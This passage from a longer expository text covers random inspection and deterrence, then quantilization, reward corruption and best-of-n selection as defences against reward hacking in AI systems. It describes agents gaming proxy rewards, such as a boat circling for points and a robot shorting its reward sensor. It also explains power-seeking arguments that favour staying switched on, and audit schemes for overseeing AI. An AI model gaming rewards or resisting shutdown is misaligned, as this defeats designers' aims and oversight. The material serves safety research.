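The other experiment separates predictability from coverage more clearly. Chile bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, each September while it breeds. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) arranged for inspectors to visit some groups of markets on a regular schedule and others on days that varied at random from week to week. Vendors caught selling hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure illegal sales, trained surveyors posed as shoppers and tried to buy the fish.

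Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19.2 percentage points compared with markets that received no inspections. Predictable visits reduced it by 6.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.036). The unpredictable schedule was harder to run because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

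Some vendors also adapted by hiding the fish in coolers and selling it on request. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed they had frozen it before the ban, which inspectors tended to accept. Across all schedules, inspections cut visible sales of fresh hake by 17.8 points, but sales of any kind fell by only 13.0 points, which was not significant. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also report that more frequent inspections worked less well, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). If it is real, vendors may have learned more from each visit about what inspectors overlooked.

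### Too few inspections to go round

Surprise is less useful when the inspector can check far fewer records than deterrence requires. Suppose she can check only five of the clerk's 100 records. If she draws them at random from all 100, each has a 5% chance of inspection, so falsifying a record earns him 0.5 on average and he has reason to falsify them all. If she instead announces that she will draw all five from a list of 50, each listed record has a 10% chance of inspection and he has nothing to gain on average by falsifying it. He can still falsify the other 50 without being caught, but he already had reason to falsify them when she drew from all 100.

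Lazear (2004) makes the same point about speed traps in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*. When police are few, they should announce where they are, because at least nobody will speed on those roads. When police are plentiful, or fines are high compared with the benefit of speeding, they should keep their locations secret so that drivers obey the law everywhere. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an agency with little capacity likewise does better in the long run by targeting one market.

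### Where deterrence breaks down

The deterrence formula depends on what the inspected party stands to lose. A bankrupt firm may not care about a larger fine, and someone who plans to leave the country may not care about a prison sentence. If P is effectively zero, the required probability is 100%, and even then inspection only removes the gain.

Inspections also miss things. If an inspection catches a violation with probability λ, the required odds rise to

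g/(λ(g + P))

which is the equilibrium inspection rate in the general model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues. With the clerk's numbers and λ = 0.5, the inspector has to check 20% of the records instead of 10%. If λ is below 0.1, checking every record would not deter him. False accusations make matters worse, because they reduce the benefit of being honest. If each inspection also wrongly penalises an honest record one time in ten, the 20% rises to about 24%.

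A draw that the inspectee can predict is no better than a fixed schedule. A draw can be predictable if the inspector uses a weak random number generator, if a colleague leaks the list, or if the inspector chooses "at random" in her head and tends to avoid the record she checked last time.

The formula also leaves out how much harm a violation does to others. The inspector needs to check only 10% of records to remove the clerk's incentive, whether a false record wastes a few pounds or kills a patient. If he falsifies one anyway, because he has misjudged the odds or made a mistake, she will miss it nine times in ten. If the harm comes before the inspection, catching him does not undo it. In the nuclear example, an inspection after the last theft may come too late. Where a single violation would be catastrophic, inspectors need to check everything or physically prevent the violation, and random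 checks can only supplement these measures.

### Inspecting AI systems

Deterrence also assumes that the inspectee responds to incentives, though this does not require careful calculation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a large population in which people copy others who seem to be doing better, without working out the odds themselves. In their model, violations become less common when inspections make violators visibly worse off. But the penalty must still affect later behaviour through foresight, experience or imitation.

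The chance of a penalty may not affect an AI system's behaviour in this way. A language model in use typically has fixed parameters, so a penalty after one task does not change how it handles the next. It may also have no information about whether or how often it is audited. Stating the odds in its instructions will affect its behaviour only if its training has made it respond to that kind of information. An operator who uses the formula to set an audit rate of 10% is assuming a gain g and a penalty P that may not correspond to anything in the system.

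The formula is more relevant while developers are still training a model on rewards and penalties. Suppose an undetected violation earns a reward of 1, a detected one earns −9, and complying earns 0. If developers check fewer than 10% of cases, violations earn more on average than compliance, and training will tend to reinforce them, whether or not the model knows the odds. Training would also tend to reinforce violations that the checks miss, just as the Chilean vendors who hid their fish did better than those who displayed it.

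Random checks are useful even for a system that nothing can deter, because they find violations and measure how common they are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 break a rule. If its operators check a random 10%, they will find about ten violations and can estimate that there are about 100 in total. They can then correct the system or withdraw it. If the system doesn't adapt, though, the checks don't need to be unpredictable. Checking every tenth action would work as well, unless the violations followed a pattern that matched the schedule. To catch as many violations as possible, operators may do better to start with the actions that look most suspicious.

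The companies that build and operate AI systems respond to incentives, so a regulator who audits them at random can deter them from cutting corners, whether or not the threat of penalties changes how their models behave.

### Why the overseen agent need not be random

The inspector randomises because someone who could predict her inspections would exploit them. The party she inspects does not have the same reason to randomise. If he intends to comply, he loses nothing when she predicts that he will.

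In some versions of the game, the inspectee also randomises between complying and violating. He violates with probability 1/4 in the small table and 2/3 on day one of von Stengel's two-day game. Nobody who wants the rule kept would choose these policies for him. In von Stengel's game, once the inspector commits to her inspection probabilities, she still inspects at random, but the inspectee follows a deterministic policy of complying as long as inspections remain.

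Inspections also reveal more about an agent with a deterministic policy, because one check of a situation settles how it will act there.

An AI system that selects benefit claims for audit should make its selections hard to predict, because claimants may adapt to them. This reason does not apply to an AI system that prepares the claims.

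## Quantilization: choosing at random among good actions

The argument for random inspection applies only to overseers. The agent they oversee may also need to randomise, because nobody can fully trust its goal. Designers can seldom write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what they want.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among high-scoring actions. The random choice is meant to limit the damage when the scores are wrong. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a powerful agent told to make money on the stock market. If its score counts only money, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

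### A score that fails at the top

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses three possible answers to one question to illustrate the problem. One is thorough, one vague and one flashy. The designers can measure each answer's proxy reward but not its true quality.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
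| Vague | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flashy | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks reliable in ordinary use because 98% of answers are thorough or vague, and it ranks those two kinds correctly. But a maximiser, an agent that always takes the top-scoring action, gives the flashy answer every time. Average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4, while the average score rises. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that most measures of success stop being good measures once someone uses them as targets.

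### Drawing from the best fraction

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person would do in the same situation. It also needs a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then chooses as follows:

1. Rank the possible actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting from the top, add up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part that fits.
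3. Draw one of these actions, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

Let the model's usual answers be the base distribution, and let q = 0.1. The flashy answer fills 0.02 of the top tenth and the thorough answer fills the other 0.08. The quantilizer therefore gives the flashy answer 20% of the time and the thorough one 80% of the time, and its average quality is 0.8. Other values of q give:

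| q | Chance of the flashy answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base distribution could produce. Quality is highest when q is about a half, and below about 0.064 the quantilizer does worse than imitation. The designers see only the proxy reward, which keeps rising as q falls.

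### A limit on how likely any action can become

Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action that falls entirely within the top fraction has Q(a) = P(a)/q, because the quantilizer spreads a total probability of 1 over actions that had a total of q. An action that only partly fits gets less, and the rest get nothing. So for every action,

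Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a) that the proxy reward leaves out, and that no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

Suppose the base distribution takes a harmful action one time in 10,000, that action does 1,000 units of harm, and its other actions are harmless. Its expected harm is 0.1. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10. It reaches 10 only if the harmful action is among the top-scoring 1%, in which case the quantilizer takes it one time in a hundred. If the harmful action has the highest score, a maximiser takes it every time, so its expected harm is 1,000.

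The designers need some idea of how much hidden harm the base distribution causes on average, because the bound is a multiple of that figure. They don't need to know which action is harmful or why.

### Why the draw has to be random

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy reward of any policy whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the hidden costs are.

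In the proof, an adversary sets the hidden costs after seeing the policy. If the policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, the adversary puts all the hidden cost on that action, and the policy breaks the limit. An acceptable policy must therefore keep every action's probability at or below P(a)/q. The quantilizer maximises expected score under these caps by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

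A deterministic policy takes one action with probability 1, so it satisfies the caps only if the base distribution takes that action with probability q or more. If the base distribution is uniform over 10,000 actions, always choosing the same action makes it 10,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the adversary can put the whole hidden cost on it. Randomising leaves the adversary no single action to target, as when the doctor flipped a coin between the two remedies, and the guarantee is again a worst-case value. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* treats quantilization as a case of a broader approach in which an agent maximises its worst score over a set of possible utility functions.

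As in other worst-case planning, randomising loses its advantage if the designers can assign probabilities to the hidden costs. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, accept that randomising would not help if errors in the reward fell at random. They compare the problem to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Programmers often shuffle the input first because someone might supply a bad one. An optimising agent creates a similar problem without any malice, because the errors that matter are those in the states it prefers.

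Penalising unusual actions does not limit losses the way quantilization does. An agent could subtract from each action's proxy reward a penalty for how rarely a human would take that action, but it would still choose the single action with the best total. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that when actions vary continuously, the loss from any such fixed choice has no limit, because the base distribution gives each exact action a probability of zero.

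### When the score leaves out benefits too

The bound on costs assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only be bad. Carey drops this assumption and writes the true value of an action as its proxy reward U plus a hidden reward I, which may be positive or negative. He takes the base distribution from human demonstrations and assumes that their average hidden reward is at least −k, because a teacher may forget to mention a danger but will usually avoid it when showing how to do the task. He then asks which policy has the best guaranteed value over every hidden reward that fits this condition.

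| Hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximiser or imitator | The larger of max U − c and E_P[U] − k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | E_P[U] − k |

Here E_Q[U] and E_P[U] are the average proxy rewards of the quantilizer and the demonstrations. With c = 0, the top row is Taylor's original case.

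If hidden losses are capped at c, a maximiser loses at most c on its top action. A quantilizer can lose just as much, because all the hidden benefits might come from the actions it rules out, with the full loss c on every other action. It would then have the same hidden loss as the maximiser but a lower proxy reward, so it makes sense either to maximise or to stay with the demonstrations.

If ordinary actions can do unlimited hidden harm, any departure from imitation can be disastrous. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions do a million units of hidden good and the other half do a million units of hidden harm, so that they cancel out. If the beneficial actions happen to score badly, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps only the harmful ones and does a million units of harm on average. MIRI concedes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.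 That could be true of any agent whose small decisions have large, unpredictable effects years later. It is less of a worry for a narrow task where the main unknown is damage done along the way.

Even in the favourable case, q has to balance two effects. Suppose that proxy rewards under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that hidden rewards are never positive, and that k = 0.1. The top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q, so the guarantee is

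100 − 50q − 0.1/q

Imitation guarantees 49.9. The best q is 0.045, which guarantees about 95.5. The guarantee falls to 89.5 at q = 0.01 and to roughly zero at q = 0.001. If k were 50 or more, no value of q would beat imitation.

### Three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of three standard simulations, each with a proxy reward that differed from what he wanted. He trained neural networks to copy human play. An imitator learned from all the demonstrations, while each quantilizer learned from only the fraction q that scored best on the proxy. For comparison, he trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximise the proxy.

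| Task | Proxy reward | True aim | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward lean | Keep going and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

In all three tasks, the maximiser scored well on the proxy but badly on the true aim, and the quantilizers did better than the maximiser. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger fractions were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract is more favourable than these results, reporting that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

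The results also did not match the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the quantilizer has a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas his networks learned from a sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly. The small sample may also have mattered. The top tenth of his 380 Video Pinball games contained only 38, and a network trained on so few could easily lose more skill than it gained from the better examples.

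Designers who can already imitate people well therefore have to show that using the proxy improves on imitation alone, since it is easy to do better than a maximiser that has failed.

### When the reward signal is corrupt

Everitt and colleagues study a related failure, in which the agent's reward signal is wrong in certain states. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and so receives the maximum reward. From the rewards alone, the robot has no more reason to doubt the reward for standing in the shower than the one for baking cakes. An agent's regret is its shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues prove that without some assumption about where the errors lie, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

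They therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt, and that the agent can reach any state and remain there. They also assume that good states are common: for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

At least (1 − δ)N states make the list. At most m of them are corrupt, and the others have a true reward of at least δ. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

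δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

A higher δ means better states but a shorter list, on which the corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which limits the average regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that maximises observed reward can have regret close to 1 under the same conditions, and so can one that tries to infer the true reward from what it observes.

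Whether randomising helps depends on what the agent randomises over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. Two common kinds of randomised agent would spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, because almost every action leads there. These are the ε-greedy agent, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks any action at random, and the softmax agent, which gives every action some chance but favours better-looking ones. Everitt and colleagues' agent chooses at random between the two states instead, so it has an even chance of choosing the good one. Randomising over whole policies can fail in the same way as randomising over actions, if many high-scoring policies get their reward from the same corrupt state.

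They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard trial-and-error method, used here with ε-greedy noise.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
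| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The formula gives δ = 0.8 because one tile in 25 is corrupt. With one goal tile, the quantilizer using this value did little better than softmax. The formula assumes that good states are common, which they were not on this grid. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45. Each agent draws a tile once and stays there, so one that draws a corrupt tile collects a false reward indefinitely.

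In many environments, an agent cannot keep earning a high reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues define a version of quantilization for these cases. It first evaluates every policy that does not change over time. They describe it as purely theoretical, because it needs far too much data and computation to use.

### Choosing again at every step

The 1/q bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, any particular sequence of actions can become

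(1/q)^T

times as likely as under the base distribution. For q = 0.1 and five steps, that is 100,000.

Suppose a medical agent sets a patient's dose on each of five days. No single dose is dangerous, but five consecutive doses from the top tenth of the usual range are fatal. A doctor who picked each day's dose independently from the usual range would give a fatal course once in 100,000 treatments. If higher doses score better on the proxy, an agent that quantilizes each day with q = 0.1 always picks from the top tenth, so every course it gives is fatal.

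This happens only if the harm depends on the combination of doses. If each day's harm depended only on that day's dose, the harms would add up, and the total would still be at most 10 times the doctor's. But designers who can't list the hidden costs are unlikely to know that the costs add up this way.

One remedy is to quantilize once, over whole courses of treatment. The fatal course then has a probability of at most 10 in 100,000, but the agent gives up some proxy reward. Suppose the agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and the base distribution draws both uniformly from that range. Quantilizing each number separately with q = 1/8 earns 1.875 on average, but makes some pairs 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair as a whole with the same q earns about 1.67 on average and makes no pair more than 8 times as likely.

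For an MDP with finitely many states, an algorithm can find such a whole-task policy in polynomial time. In a large or open-ended task, though, the agent would need a trusted distribution over entire courses of action, which is much harder to obtain than one over single actions. The alternative is to quantilize each step separately, but draw from a larger share of the actions. To keep the overall factor over five steps at 10, the agent has to draw from the best 63% of actions at every step. Longer tasks require an even larger share, which brings the agent closer to plain imitation.

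### Where a trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. You only need to trust the heap as a whole, not any particular apple. The paper then asks where trusted distributions come from, how to estimate their expected error, and how to decide how much risk to accept.

The usual suggestion is for a quantilizer to choose among actions drawn from a model of human behaviour. A model that predicted people extremely well might be nearly certain what a given person would do, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model gives a wider range of actions, but some of them are the model's own mistakes, which no human would make, so our trust in people is no reason to trust them.

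Quantilization can also make rare disasters in the base distribution more likely. If people take a catastrophic action once in a million decisions and it happens to score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may take it once in a thousand. Removing known catastrophes from the base distribution helps, since a quantilizer never takes an action with a base probability of zero. But designers can only remove the catastrophes they have thought of, and quantilization was meant to protect against the others.

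*Embedded Agency* also warns that adjusting the risk level seems to improve performance while increasing the danger, until the system fails, possibly all at once. With the flashy answer, for example, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.02 raises the proxy reward only from 0.621 to 0.640, while true quality drops by more than half. An operator who tuned q by the proxy reward would choose the worst setting. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different defence against reward hacking, likewise lists the difficulty of assessing what is "good enough" as quantilization's main shortcoming.

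### Power and successors

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises a different objection to quantilizers, which it counts among the decision rules that a change of goal can redirect towards different outcomes. If many more outcomes require an agent to keep its options open than to give them up, these rules favour keeping them open under most goals.

Suppose ten outcomes are available. Nine require the agent to stay switched on, and in the tenth it shuts down. The base distribution gives all ten equal probability, and q = 0.1, so the quantilizer picks the highest-scoring outcome. If you shuffle the scores among the outcomes at random, the highest score has a 90% chance of belonging to an outcome where the agent stays on, even if the agent doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

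The formal result for quantilizers uses a uniform base distribution like this one, under which an agent that ignored its goal would also stay on nine times in ten. In reply to worries about power, MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if a more selective base distribution makes doing so very improbable. If people would try to seize resources once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would try at most once in 10,000. But people also gain influence in ordinary ways, such as saving money or asking for wider access to a computer system. These actions are common in the base distribution, so the bound does little to restrain an agent that scores higher by taking them.

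MIRI gives a similar answer to the objection that an agent content with good results might build a maximiser to get them. A quantilizer will rarely do this if building maximisers is rare in the base distribution. That works for an agent that books flights, but software engineers build optimisers all the time, and an agent that imitates them may do so too. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Designers would need another way to keep its successors within the same limits.

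### Is it worth the loss in performance?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It focuses on safeguards that developers can easily add to current methods, such as better oversight during training, monitoring and access control. Quantilization is further from practical use. The *Quantilization* reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Even a working quantilizer would lose some performance, because it would often choose an action that scores below the best one.

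The loss depends on how much better the best action is than the other good ones. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantilizer would therefore give up that extra score to choose among a wide range of winning routes, and the designers wanted the agent to win.

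The loss is much greater for hard problems. If people would find a new proof once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that imitates them needs q to be about one in a million to find it reliably. The bound then allows hidden harm up to a million times that of the base distribution, so it offers little protection. Quantilization therefore suits tasks that people already do fairly well and that need only a modest improvement.

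Quantilization also helps less when the proxy is poor. If every high-scoring action is harmful, choosing at random among them only changes which harm occurs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, concludes that optimising less does not fix an inherently unreliable reward, and that even a better reward fails under excessive optimisation. It recommends both improving the reward and limiting how far a model may drift from its original behaviour.

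Developers of language models already limit such drift, usually by adding a penalty during training that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The usual penalty applies to the average drift over all answers, so a few answers can still become far more likely than they were at the start. A quantilizer prevents this by capping how much more likely each action can become.

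## Choosing among sampled answers in language models

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, so it can supply a quantilizer's base distribution. Developers can't rank all the answers, but they can sample a few and score them, usually with a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict how good an answer is. Its scores are a proxy reward and tend to be least reliable for unusual answers.

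### Best-of-n

The most common method is best-of-n sampling:

1. Draw n answers independently from the language model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n draws. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. Best-of-n therefore never makes an answer more than n times as likely as under the model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression to bound how far best-of-n can depart from the model overall. With n = 100, an answer that the model gives one time in a million has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being returned.

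In best-of-n sampling, n plays roughly the same role as 1/q in a quantilizer, and the average of any non-negative hidden harm can rise at most n-fold. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks from the top tenth of answers, while best-of-10 does so only 65% of the time, because all ten draws may fall below it.

In the previous section's example of thorough, vague and flashy answers, the flashy answer has the highest score but the lowest quality, and the model gives it 2% of the time. Best-of-10 returns it 18% of the time, close to the quantilizer's 20%. Average quality is highest with four draws, at 0.844, and with 19 or more draws it is lower than with one.

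### A penalty on average drift

Developers can instead train the model to earn higher scores. The penalty on average drift mentioned in the previous section is then usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) is the new one,

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence (KL) is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. Training aims to maximise the average score minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

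Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that an answer can become exponentially more likely as the penalty weakens. Suppose β = 0.1, one answer has an original probability of one in a million and a score of 1, and all other answers score 0. The trained model gives the high-scoring answer 2.2% of the time, about 21,600 times as often as before. The KL divergence is only 0.194, because the probabilities of the other answers have hardly changed.

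Best-of-2 can have almost the same KL divergence, but it can at most double any answer's probability. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.193 for n = 2. A developer who monitors only the KL divergence could not tell these two cases apart.

### Why more draws eventually lower quality

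Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a toy example in which the proxy score x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer's true quality is

x¹²(1 − x)/C

where C scales the maximum to 1. Quality rises with the score up to x = 12/13, or about 0.92, and then falls to zero. The average quality under best-of-n is n/(C(n + 12)(n + 13)), which gives:

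| Draws | Average score | KL divergence | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 2.93 | 0.43 |
| 156 | 0.99 | 4.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 0.03 |

With 156 draws, quality is back to what it was with a single draw, although the average score has almost doubled. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

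An extra draw changes the result only if it outscores all the others. It then replaces a high-scoring answer with one that scores even higher, which lowers average quality if quality falls at the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if quality has a single peak as the score rises, the average quality of the selected answer has at most one peak as the number of draws rises. A reward model that is accurate on most answers can still cause this decline, because selection depends heavily on the top scores. With 64 draws, the selected answer comes from the top-scoring 1% of answers almost half the time.

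### Errors with heavy tails

How fast large errors become rare also matters. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores have a heavy tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose an answer from the original model scores above t with probability 1/t². A new model could give answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behave as before. Those answers alone add at least 10 to its average score. They are ten million times as likely as before, yet the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015. If their high scores are all errors, the new model is no better than the original, and the KL penalty has hardly increased. With a light tail,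 where the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), adding 10 to the average in this way would require a divergence of about 10, however large t was.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. The researchers also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using their highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They warn that future rewards may have heavier tails, and note that bounding the score prevents this.

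Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times more likely, so a ten-million-fold increase requires an n of at least ten million, but it cannot make uninformative scores informative. Gui and colleagues analyse scoring errors that are independent of an answer's true quality, assuming that quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average quality of the chosen answer keeps rising towards that limit as n grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially, quality levels off below the limit. If they have a heavy tail, quality eventually returns to the average for a single draw. When errors instead depend on quality and vary most for bad answers, quality can fall below that average, even if the errors follow a bell curve.

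### Softer ways to choose

Khalaf and colleagues discuss two selection rules that use more randomness. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns answer i with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λrⱼ)

where rᵢ is its score. At λ = 0, every draw has an equal chance, so the method imitates the model. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If the three draws are one thorough, one vague and one flashy answer, best-of-3 always returns the flashy one. With λ = 10, soft best-of-3 returns it 49% of the time, the thorough one 41% and the vague one 10%.

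In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a Reddit post and altered the scores so that, among the top 5%, better summaries scored lower. With 50 or more draws, soft selection with a well-chosen λ did about 10% better than best-of-n on their measure of true quality.

Their other rule, best-of-Poisson, samples a random number of answers and returns the top-scoring one. The number of answers is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. No answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as it is under the model.

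Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, which makes it a mixture of best-of-n policies. By the averaging argument, its average quality can't exceed that of the best fixed number of draws. In the toy example, that limit is 0.68, achieved with 12 draws. Its advantage is in KL divergence, which is never higher for a mixture than the average for its parts. If scores are spread evenly, its divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for its average score. It can therefore substitute for training with a KL penalty while using less compute, but it can over-optimise a faulty score in the same way.

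Both rules need a good setting. Khalaf and colleagues find one by measuring true quality on a sample of answers, for instance with a stronger but more expensive judge. If the proxy is misleading at every level, the best setting is to ignore it and imitate the model.

### Correcting the score

Developers can also lower the scores of suspicious answers and then pick the highest-scoring one. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they use its prediction error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is and subtract a multiple of that error from the answer's score.

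They trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 problems, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers subjects other than mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, generated the answers. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
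|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

Combining familiarity with the reward model's score worked best on familiar problems. On the other two sets, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better, because the reward model had become misleading. The way familiarity is measured also matters. When Yu and colleagues measured it using the features of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws was at best 74.9%, compared with 81.0% using the reward model's features.

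Some of the gain may come from penalising answers that ignore the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the correction moved it to 996th. The answer ignored the required format, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it was so unfamiliar. A method that favours familiar answers could also reject a correct but original one.

Another correction is to average several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if k bounded reward models are independent and right on average, the loss from using their average instead of the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

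### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average score that any method can reach for a given KL divergence. They compared this limit with the scores reached by best-of-n, for n up to 10,000, and by two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n stayed close to the limit throughout, while both training algorithms fell well short at every divergence tested. Best-of-n was therefore near-optimal at raising the score on these tasks, but raising a faulty score may not improve the answers.

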